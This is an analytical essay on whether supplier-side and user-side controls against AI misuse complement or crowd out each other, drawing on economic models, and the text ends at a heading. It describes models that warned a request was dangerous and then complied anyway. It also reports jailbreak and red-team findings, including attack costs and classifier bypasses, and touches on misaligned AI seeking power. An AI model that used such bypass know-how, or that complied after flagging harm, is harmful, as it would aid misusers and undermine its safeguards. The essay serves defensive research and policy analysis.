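# Preventing AI misuse: do controls on suppliers and controls on users complement or crowd out each other?

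## Who can prevent misuse, and what it means for controls to complement each other

AI misuse is the use of an AI system by a person to cause harm, either on purpose or through serious carelessness. Fraudsters use chatbots to write to their victims, and people can use image generators to make pornographic pictures of others without their consent. Most of these systems are dual-use, meaning they can serve both harmful and legitimate purposes. For example, a model that can draft a scam message can also draft a sales letter.

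Many parties can prevent misuse. Suppliers are the companies that build AI models (developers) and those that offer products based on them (deployers). Their supplier-side controls include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering and monitoring its inputs and outputs, and limiting who gets access. User-side controls work through the user, the person or organisation that directs the system, by means of permission settings, parental controls, workplace rules or penalties for harmful use. The target of misuse, or an intermediary, can also put up outside defences, such as patching software or screening DNA orders. Governments can require or pay for any of these measures. But governments and companies have limited money and attention, so it matters whether a control in one place makes controls elsewhere more useful, less useful or less likely to be adopted.

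### What counts as misuse

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse more narrowly, as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. The wider definition also covers people such as a lawyer who files a language model's invented citations without checking them. Workplace rules, liability and product warnings apply to both careless and malicious users, but a careless user will often welcome a safeguard that a fraudster tries to get round. Anderljung and Hazell concede that what counts as harm is partly a political judgement, and they keep to cases that most people would recognise as harmful.

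Misuse differs from misalignment, in which a system acts against the wishes of everyone involved. A chatbot that writes a convincing love letter for a scammer is being misused, but it has done what its user asked. An agent that deletes a database it was told to tidy is misaligned, and the threat of prison can't deter this because nobody wanted it to happen. Technical alignment, the training of a model to act as intended, can address both problems. A model that did whatever its users asked would offer no protection against malicious ones, so developers intend their models to refuse some requests. Training them to refuse is therefore alignment work aimed at misuse.

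### One fraud, from the training run to the victim

Romance scams, in which victims send money to a fake partner, are much older than AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using both hand-typed ChatGPT prompts and an automated chatbot. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI's first separate count of AI-related scams, for 2025, was 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint.

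It is harder to say how much of such a loss depends on the AI. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) reports a romance-scam study in which bots got people to install a suspicious app 46% of the time and humans 18%. At those rates, a scammer who lost his bot and had to write his own messages would still get about two-fifths as many installs. That fits with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which found that misusers across different kinds of operation were adding AI to workflows they already had.

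Anderljung and Hazell describe a "misuse chain" of three stages. The misuser first needs capabilities, only some of which come from AI. The misuse then causes harm, and afterwards other people respond to it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the same path by actor into seven stages: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, developers, deployers, enabling platforms and end users.

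Chip makers and cloud providers can turn customers away, but a scammer on an ordinary chatbot subscription never deals with them. The developer can strip harmful material from the training data or train the model to refuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that developers first test whether a model is capable of severe harm, and add refusal training and restricted access if it is. Refusal training does little against romance scams, because the messages read like any other affectionate messages. The deployer, however, can check new customers against lists of known fraudsters, reserve some functions for verified users, and look for patterns across hundreds of requests from one account that no single request would reveal.

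The scammer also needs things that no model provides, such as messaging accounts that look real and somewhere to receive the money. Curl and Rozenshtein call the platforms that supply these "the last major chokepoint before harm occurs". A platform can demand identification or close accounts that act together. The target's mail filter can flag a suspicious message whether or not AI wrote it. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would receive 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it.

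Once the money has gone, police and courts can pursue the scammer, and refund rules determine who bears the loss. US law lets credit-card holders contest unauthorised charges above $50. The card company therefore has to bear much of the cost of fraud, which gives it a reason to spend on security beforehand. In this way, a measure at the end of the chain can strengthen one in the middle.

A user who commits deliberate fraud will not switch on his own permission settings, so user-side control consists mostly of penalties. Curl and Rozenshtein apply the legal idea of the "least-cost avoider", which makes whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost responsible for it, and suggest that for intentional misuse this may be the end user. But they note that courts need a defendant who is identifiable and within their jurisdiction. A scammer in Cambodia with victims in Indonesia may meet neither condition.

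### Why early measures block more legitimate use

Almost any measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff, and they expect it to be worse near the start of the chain, where whoever applies the measure knows least about what the output is for. Export controls on chips hold back medical research as well as weapons research. A model trained to refuse questions about breaking into a network also refuses the security staff who protect that network. A bank, by contrast, can see that a customer is about to send her savings to an account she has never paid before.

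The two authors express the tradeoff as a product of two ratios:

*value ratio × targetedness ratio*

The value ratio is the total harm from misuses divided by the total benefit from legitimate uses. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses that a measure catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it mistakenly catches, with a further adjustment if the measure affects the two kinds of use to different degrees. (The paper's verbal definition inverts this fraction, but its equation matches the definition here and fits its argument.) If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than it destroys benefit, ignoring the cost of running it.

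Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are misuses, and the average misuse does 500 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. The value ratio is about 0.5. A filter that catches 90% of misuses and blocks 1% of legitimate requests has a targetedness ratio of 90, so the product is 45. That filter stops 900 misuses and blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests. It is well worth having even though it blocks about eleven legitimate requests for every misuse it stops. But a filter's value depends heavily on its accuracy. Anderljung and Hazell mention an early OpenAI detector of AI-written text with a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. A misuse filter with those rates would have a targetedness ratio of 2.9 and a product of about 1.4, which might not cover its running costs.

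They advise preferring measures late in the chain where those suffice, and restricting capabilities when the harm is severe, the later measures are weak or the restriction is well targeted. Curl and Rozenshtein agree that upstream measures are blunter, but add that precise downstream measures require somebody to monitor particular uses, and that whoever does this may lack the resources or the incentive. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter version of the argument, Anderljung and Hazell describe how controls interact, writing that capability restrictions "will be less redundant" where measures at other stages are not very effective.

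### Three separate questions

People who say that one control undermines another may have quite different things in mind.

People who say that one control complements or crowds out another may mean that it changes the other's marginal value. Two controls are complements if each is worth more when the other is in place, and substitutes if each is worth less, though both may still help. Their value can change even if nobody's behaviour does. For example, if chatbots refuse most requests for scam scripts, a bank's fraud team has fewer scams to catch, however hard it works, so the two controls are substitutes.

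Crowding out happens when one party does less for safety because another does more or is required to. For example, the bank might cut its fraud team because it hears about the chatbots' refusals. Controls that are substitutes don't always lead to crowding out, since the law may fix what both parties must do. Crowding out can also happen when it isn't justified, such as when the bank overestimates what the chatbots refuse.

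Finally, one control could crowd out another politically. Legislators who have passed a law on AI developers may feel that they have dealt with fraud, and drop a bill on bank refunds that would have worked well alongside it. Curl and Rozenshtein raise a similar worry when they say that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, since it creates "the illusion of oversight". They offer no measurements to support this warning, and answering the other two questions would not settle whether it is right.

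### What a second control adds

Marginal value is the easiest of these to work out with numbers. Let misusers make *A* attempts. A supplier-side control stops a share *s* of them, and a user-side control stops a share *u* of whatever reaches it. If the two fail independently of each other, the harm that remains, counted in successful attempts, is

*A*(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*).

With 1,000 attempts, *s* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8, the supplier's control lets 100 through, and the user-side control stops 80 of those, leaving 20. Alone, the user-side control would have stopped 800. It still stops four-fifths of the attempts that reach it, but far fewer reach it. Likewise, the supplier's control stops 900 attempts alone, but adding it to the user-side control stops only 180 more.

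So independent layers both help, but they are still substitutes at the margin, because each prevents less misuse when the other is already in place. If a successful attempt causes a loss of $40,000, near the average reported in FBI complaints, the user-side control saves $32 million by itself but $3.2 million as a second layer. At a cost of $10 million, it would be worth paying for by itself but not as a second layer.

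Independence is a strong assumption, because a patient and skilled misuser may well defeat both controls, while a clumsy one would be stopped by either. The table holds fixed the number of attempts each control stops on its own (900 and 800) and changes only how many get past both.

| Pattern of failures | Attempts that get through | Attempts the user-side control adds |
|---|---|---|
| The user-side control catches everything the supplier misses | 0 | 100 |
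| Independent failures | 20 | 80 |
| Everything the supplier misses also defeats the user-side control | 100 | 0 |

Diversity between the layers clearly helps, but none of these rows shows complements, and no other pattern of overlap could. If each control catches a fixed set of attempts, the second adds only the attempts in its set that the first missed. At best, the two controls catch entirely different attempts, and neither changes the other's value. They can be complements only if one changes what the other can catch.

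Information from the supplier can make the two controls complements. Suppose the user-side control is penalties, and without any records the police trace so few scammers that penalties stop only 5% of attempts, or 50 in 1,000. Now the supplier blocks 90% of attempts and also keeps logs, which allow penalties to stop 80% of the attempts that remain. Of the 100 attempts that get past the supplier, penalties stop 80 and 20 succeed. That is the same number of successes as in the independent case, but the controls are now complements because penalties stop more attempts with the supplier's control than without it (80 against 50). In general, if the supplier blocks a share *s* of attempts, and penalties stop a share *u*₀ unaided and *u*₁ with the supplier's information, penalties gain from the supplier's control when (1 − *s*)*u*₁ is greater than *u*₀. This condition is fairly demanding when *s*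 is high. If penalties had stopped 10% of attempts unaided, they would have stopped 100 alone and 80 after the supplier, making the controls substitutes again. A supplier that kept logs but blocked nothing would meet the condition whenever the logs helped penalties stop more attempts.

Anderljung and Hazell give several examples of supplier-side measures that work mainly by helping others. A supplier might let police with a warrant trace text to an account, or put a statistical watermark in its model's output so that platforms can recognise it. A watermark does not stop fraud by itself, and it places little burden on legitimate users. They acknowledge that it may not survive paraphrasing by a second model. Suppliers also receive information from others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of another Cambodian network that began with a lead from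 WhatsApp. OpenAI then passed further signals to industry partners and the authorities.

### When one party relies on another

Crowding out depends on incentives, which *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) describes with a simple model. Two parties choose efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂. The system holds with probability *P*(*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂)), where *F* describes how the efforts combine and *P* rises with *F* at a diminishing rate. Party *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system holds, and each unit of effort costs it *c*ᵢ, so it maximises *v*ᵢ*P*(*F*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Varian had programmers and system administrators in mind, but the two parties could also be an AI company and a bank. Suppose the company would choose an effort of 10 if it acted alone, and the bank would choose 6.

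**Total effort.** *F* is the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂. Each party adds effort only until the total reaches the level it wants, so the company supplies 10 and the bank nothing. If a law now makes the bank supply 4, the company cuts back to 6 and the total stays at 10, so crowding out is complete. The total is also too low, because neither party counts the other's gain. The party doing the work may not be the one that could do it more cheaply.

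Independent layers are an example of this case if each unit of effort removes a constant proportion of the remaining attempts. Then 1 − *s* = e^(−*x*₁) and 1 − *u* = e^(−*x*₂), and the harm formula becomes *A*e^(−(*x*₁ + *x*₂)), which depends only on the sum.

Reliability can fall when one party chooses first. If the company commits to doing nothing, the bank will supply 6, and the company may well prefer 6 from the bank to 10 that it has to supply itself. Varian shows that reliability is never higher when one party chooses first than when both choose at once. In models of AI supply chains, a developer similarly acts before a deployer.

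**Best shot.** *F* is the larger of the two efforts, so a second, smaller effort adds nothing. This matches the bottom row of the table, where the supplier's control stops everything the user-side control would have stopped. Only one party makes any effort. If the bank is required to supply 10, the company's effort drops to zero.

In the **weakest-link** case, *F* is the smaller of the two efforts. Neither party gains by exceeding the other, and each will match the other up to its own limit. Any common level from 0 to 6 is stable, and Varian treats 6 as the likely outcome because both parties prefer it. If the law raises the bank's effort to 8, the company also raises its effort to 8, so there is no free riding of the usual kind. Raising only the company's effort achieves nothing, because the bank stays at 6. Tracing a scammer is a weakest-link task when it requires both the company's logs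 and the bank's payment records.

Rival AI suppliers can also form a weakest-link system, because a misuser with a choice of models needs only the least guarded one that will do the job. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the misusers it caught were increasingly using several models. In Varian's analysis, adding parties with differing costs makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so, which is discouraging if the number of capable models keeps growing. Varian also notes that the least-cost-avoider principle, which puts all the responsibility on the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, is correct only in rather special circumstances, such as total effort, whereas a weakest-link system needs both parties to act.

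These predictions assume that each party can tell what the other is doing and cares only about its own gains and costs. A company with a reputation to protect or a legal duty to meet might keep up its effort even when these assumptions imply it would stop.

In a final variation, Varian accounts for the misuser's incentives by letting an attacker's effort subtract from the defender's. If the defender's cost per unit of effort, relative to what it stands to lose, is lower than the attacker's cost relative to the prize, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter him. If it is higher, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps trying. A chatbot that writes a scammer's messages lowers his costs, which can shift the contest from the first outcome to the second unless defence also gets cheaper.

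## The case for stopping misuse at the model and the service

In Varian's contest between attacker and defender, the advantage goes to the side whose extra effort costs less relative to what it has at stake. The case for relying mainly on suppliers is largely that their effort costs the least. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and when one of them improves a filter, the change applies to all its users at once. Strengthening banks, power companies and private inboxes instead requires many thousands of organisations to act.

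Suppliers can also act without knowing who the misuser is. Curl and Rozenshtein pointed out that a court needs a defendant it can identify and reach, but a model's refusal works just as well against an anonymous user abroad, and it works before anyone has lost money. Suppliers see more of the misuse as well. A bank may see one suspicious payment, while the company that runs the chatbot has the account's whole history and can compare it with other accounts.

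Finally, developers can find out what a model can do before anyone outside the company uses it. This matters most for harms too large to compensate or punish afterwards, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote protocols for laboratory work with viruses. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out. Still, the result suggests that in this field a model supplies something that a misuser lacks and can't easily get elsewhere. Withholding it should therefore make more difference than denying a chatbot to a romance scammer.

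### From training data to account bans

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 GovAI survey by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, covers extreme harms of this kind. Its focus is people and groups other than states who might use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Duan and colleagues sort current practice into five safeguards at three levels. At the model level, developers filter the training data and train the model further afterwards. At the service level, they monitor use and control access. The fifth safeguard, testing before release, is at a level that Duan and colleagues call governance, because the results inform the decision to release the model and the design of the other safeguards.

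Developers can filter dangerous material out of the text from which a language model gets most of its knowledge. Before training, the developer runs a screening program over this huge collection, removes the documents that score as dangerous, and trains the model on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that this produces safeguards that resist tampering. O'Brien explains in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model's parameters, whereas filtering aims to stop the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* is about open-weight models, but filtering also helps a company that runs its own service, because a misuser who gets past the refusals will find less dangerous knowledge in the model.

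Filtering is imprecise, though, because deleting a document also removes its harmless contents. That may be why filtering individual words and word fragments has worked better than filtering whole documents, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026. A developer that has removed too much or too little may have to retrain the model from scratch, which *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) describes as feasible only for well-resourced actors. The same paper adds that a filtered model can still use information that someone supplies in the conversation. The UK AI Security Institute regards the evidence for filtering as early and considers it unclear how precisely filtering can target harmful capabilities.

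Unlearning, or removing knowledge from a finished model, would avoid the retraining. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this as technically elusive so far. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) cites findings that many unlearning methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes how the model uses it. The developer collects harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, then adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to decline the first kind and answer the second. The model must then extend this pattern to requests it was not trained on, so refusal training takes few resources to run, but its mistakes are hard to predict. Developers use "jailbreak" for any technique that gets a model to answer despite its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works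 on most harmful requests in a subject, so it is far more useful to a misuser than one that yields a single answer.

A classifier adds a check outside the model. It is usually a smaller AI system that reads the user's request, and often the reply as the model produces it, and scores the exchange for likely harm. If the score passes a threshold, the service stops the reply. The supplier can choose the threshold and can retrain the classifier without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes setting the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. These requests form a "safety margin": a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only them, and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous.

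Classifiers judge individual exchanges, while account monitoring looks for patterns across them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes monitoring as detecting attempts to get at dangerous capabilities, then responding in time to prevent severe harm. Detection can use classifier scores, signals from inside the model or people reading samples of its output. The provider might then restrict or ban a user who keeps triggering alarms. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, in part to find attacks that operate across many requests.

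Tests before release determine how much of this protection a model needs. Google DeepMind's researchers propose testing models on tasks that stand in for parts of a real attack, with a threshold score chosen in advance. If a model exceeds the threshold, it gets safeguards, and a red team of testers acting as attackers tries to defeat them. If the testers succeed, the safeguards need strengthening. Because real attackers may try much harder than the testers, the red team might get full knowledge of the safeguards or face a deliberately weakened version. The researchers prefer testers who did not help build the safeguards.

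Anthropic did something similar in 2026. In April it gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it did so because it had concluded that no existing safeguards were sufficient. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with new classifiers. *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

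### How often safeguards stop misuse, and what they cost

Anthropic has also published some of the most detailed measurements of classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several designs that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered testers bounties for universal jailbreaks, which were tested on eight target questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, and each of those answers scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's when checked against a list of harmful details.

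| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheap version of this, backed by a more accurate one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

Judging the reply together with the request seems to make a system about twice as hard to defeat, although the counts are small. Testers found two vulnerabilities in the second design, compared with about four expected at the first design's rate, so the difference could be luck. The third result is better evidence because testers found five when the first design's rate would have given about eleven. However, the bounty terms and target questions had changed by then, and experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third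 design, with substantial effort.

The third design also needs much less computation. Its first classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the second. A flag at the first stage leads only to a closer look, so many false alarms are acceptable there. In the final version, the first stage is a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity, which the service has already computed. As a result, the final version needs less than one-fortieth of the computation used by the single classifier in the second row. Anthropic's earlier published system added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, and the single classifier added about 1.5 times as much, so the final version probably adds around 1%.

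Cunningham and colleagues measured wrongful refusals by running the final version on real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, against 0.38% for the earlier system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. If a filter with this error rate caught 90% of misuses, its targetedness ratio would be 1,800, against 90 for the filter in the earlier example. It would be as worthwhile as that filter even if misuse were twenty times rarer, which matters for weapons that hardly anyone tries to build.

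These classifiers cover a narrow subject that few people ask about. Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5 also cover hacking and most of biology and chemistry, and at launch they triggered in just under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the broader filter clearly interferes with far more legitimate work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic applied them consistently.

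Anthropic soon had to make its safeguards stricter. Researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for over two weeks. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass had exposed no special capability. It still trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in routine programming. Its later model, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but still deliberately blocked some harmless uses.

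Skilled testers have usually got past AI systems' safeguards eventually. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But the effort required had risen steeply, at least for biological misuse, the best-defended subject. Its experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known technique to jailbreak one system, but more than seven hours and a new technique for another released six months later. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Fable 5 appears to have held up better. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, though the institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. These figures aren't closely comparable, since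 a thousand hours of work by bounty hunters may achieve less than a few days by a specialist team.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, compares four leading models under the same automated attacks. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every subject tested cost $58. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with these attacks would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert could probably find more jailbreaks.

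The gap of more than two hundredfold shows that some suppliers are doing a poor job, but also how much they could improve. A carefully reasoned framework from Google's researchers evidently didn't guarantee strong safeguards in the company's own Gemini. Yet according to FAR.AI, every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money companies put in, which law or customers might be able to change.

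It is much harder to estimate how many attacks seven hours of expert effort or a $14,000 price would prevent. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, proposes using the red team's estimate of the effort in a model of how much help misusers would still get from the AI. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that relating the difficulty of an attack to overall risk needs more work. A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Evidence on how well safeguards work in ordinary use remains limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

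Imperfect safeguards are usually layered. The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds that combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens protection against misuse. As the formula for independent layers showed, each layer may still be worth less when others are in place. Classifiers and account bans are probably an exception. Testers needed about 113,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability in the single classifier. If the classifier flagged half of an attacker's queries, and the supplier closed an account after 100 flags, the attacker would go through more than 500 accounts before succeeding once. The classifier forces the attacker to experiment, which gives the supplier more failed attempts to notice, and the bans make it harder to keep trying until something works. Each control therefore makes the other more useful, at least until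 somebody publishes a working jailbreak that others can use on the first attempt. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 relies on this combination. The company considers universal jailbreaks probably impossible to rule out, and tries to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

Delaying misuse has some value even if safeguards eventually fail. The UK institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when misusers can use it cheaply. How much the buffer helps depends on whether others use it to patch software or prepare for attacks, so supplier safeguards and outside defences are complements in this respect.

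### Requests that do not reveal their purpose

All of these safeguards except access control rely mainly on what a user asks for, and a security engineer and a burglar can ask for the same thing. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, shows how badly models can handle this. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. It wrote three versions of each request, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no particular purpose or claimed to be a researcher. The technical content stayed the same, but models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research. A terrorist can easily claim to be a researcher, so a safeguard that gives much weight to the claim mostly stops people who admit they intend harm.

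Part of this failure has little to do with ambiguity. Models fully refused 57% of all requests. In another 15%, about a third of those they didn't fully refuse, they warned that the request was dangerous or began to refuse it, then supplied the content anyway. The model had already flagged the danger in these cases, so better training should be able to fix them without any knowledge of who is asking. The sample also consisted mostly of open-weight models, so the results are weaker evidence about a service with Anthropic's classifiers around it.

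When the purpose of a request is unclear, suppliers can sometimes refuse it whatever the purpose. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for instructions to make a nerve agent, for example, so a service loses little by refusing everyone. The UK institute suggests this may be one reason some subjects are easier to defend than others. Suppliers can also check the account's other activity or let verified professionals past the filter.

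Another option is to reduce the harm from wrongly flagging legitimate requests. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the service tells the user. Suppose the classifiers flag 90% of misuses and 5% of legitimate requests, for a targetedness ratio of 18. If the older model's answer keeps 80% of the value of Fable 5's for a legitimate user but gives a misuser only half the harmful help, the effective ratio rises to 45 (0.9 × 0.5 divided by 0.05 × 0.2). However, the switch prevents no harm if the older model is just as useful to the misuser.

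This is true of much everyday misuse, including romance scams. In the terrorism benchmark, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those on operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations, topics that come up in many more innocent requests. Suppliers can therefore do a lot to prevent weapons misuse by refusing requests, but for fraud they have to rely more on spotting suspicious accounts.

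### Whether better-aligned models are better tools for misusers

Another objection is that the research behind these safeguards may increase misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. An AGI whose goals differ from ours might try to take power from humanity, since power is useful for almost any goal. The standard remedy is to align it with human goals. But an AGI that reliably does what people want will also do what malicious people want, and whoever controls it could use it to seize power. A would-be dictator could do little with a system that ignored his instructions. The paper adds that the same tradeoff may exist for current systems, with less at stake.

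How far this objection applies to a method depends on whose wishes the method makes the model follow. The paper's working definition of an aligned system is one that tries to do what its "designers/users" want, but the two disagree whenever a user asks for something the designer has ruled out. The objection applies directly to training that makes a model better at understanding and carrying out its user's intentions. An agent that reliably completes long tasks will do so whether the task is booking a holiday or running a fraud. Refusal training makes the model follow the designer against the user, so it protects against outside misusers but leaves the designer's own power intact. Monitoring and access control needn't make the model more obedient to anyone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses both against misuse and against models that have turned out misaligned, so work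 on them can reduce both risks.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They call the tradeoff context-dependent because neither half of the dilemma always holds. A misaligned AGI might not seek extreme power if, for example, it were guided by competing habits instead of one overriding goal. They doubt, though, that this would make it safe. How aligned a system must be before someone can misuse it varies with the circumstances, and an aligned system leads to catastrophe only if people with bad aims get to direct it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think that some alignment methods could, in principle, add nothing to the risk of misuse, so which methods increase it is an empirical question.

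Anthropic's products offer a small piece of evidence that a supplier can reduce what misusers get from a model without making it less aligned. Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, are the same underlying model, and Anthropic expects them to be similarly aligned. Yet in Anthropic's tests without attempts at evasion, Fable 5's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on hacking tasks at which Mythos 5 excels.

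This answers the objection for misuse by customers, but not for misuse by the supplier or by a government that can give the supplier orders. Google DeepMind's paper defines misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's wishes, so its strategy doesn't cover these cases. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* argues that data filtering, further training and controls on a running model are dual-use. A company that can keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen could use the same methods to keep it from learning about a massacre. The paper also warns that someone who filters or manipulates public data can influence other models trained on it without their developers knowing. Safeguards are easier to improve because there are few leading suppliers, but for the same reason only a few people would have to agree to use them for other purposes.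 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accordingly consider technical measures such as robustness and control essential, and good governance especially important.

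## The case for punishing harmful use and strengthening defences outside the model

Refusal training does little against romance scams because a scammer's messages read like anyone else's. In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most misuse is similarly hard to tell apart from legitimate use. If they are right, better training can't solve the problem, and most of the effort should go into defences outside the model.

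### What a model cannot see

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful file or web page. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker never gives it to the model that writes the email. The model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write any emails at all.

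Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio expresses the same point in numbers. If a model can't distinguish phishing from ordinary business email, any rule it follows will block the same share of both, so the ratio is 1. Blocking is then worthwhile only if phishing does more harm than all the other emails do good.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context himself. They say the same of biological weapons, since most of what a bioterrorist would ask is ordinary biology. They also argue that information on making pathogens is readily available online, which looks less convincing now that the UK AI Security Institute has found that novices with AI do much better than novices with only the internet. But they are right that a bioterrorist would still have to obtain materials and grow cells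 without getting infected.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending "attack surfaces", the places where people put a model's output to harmful use. For phishing, these defences include email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. The two would also change the purpose of red teaming. Since testers will always find that a model can be misused, they should instead work out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside groups to lead this work, because a developer gains little from discovering an attack that it can't prevent.

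Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The same goes for reproducing copyrighted text that a model has memorised. The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person shown has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew the example, though they still consider it reasonable for developers to block all nude images. Such a block has a low targetedness ratio, but it destroys little benefit, at least compared with a ban on writing emails.

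Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to relying on a model's refusals, not to supplier-side controls in general. They consider it much easier to detect misuse by monitoring accounts than to build safety into a model, partly because an analyst may have the finished attack as evidence. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of the original essay's points but rejects blanket statements about where safety measures belong. The original essay also allows exceptions, so the disagreement is mainly about how common they are. AI agents may be making them more common. An agent told to write an email, build a fake login page and collect the passwords has evidence of the whole fraud, whereas a chatbot asked only for the email does not. A careful misuser could still divide the work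 among several agents, though this would be less convenient.

### Regulating use instead of development

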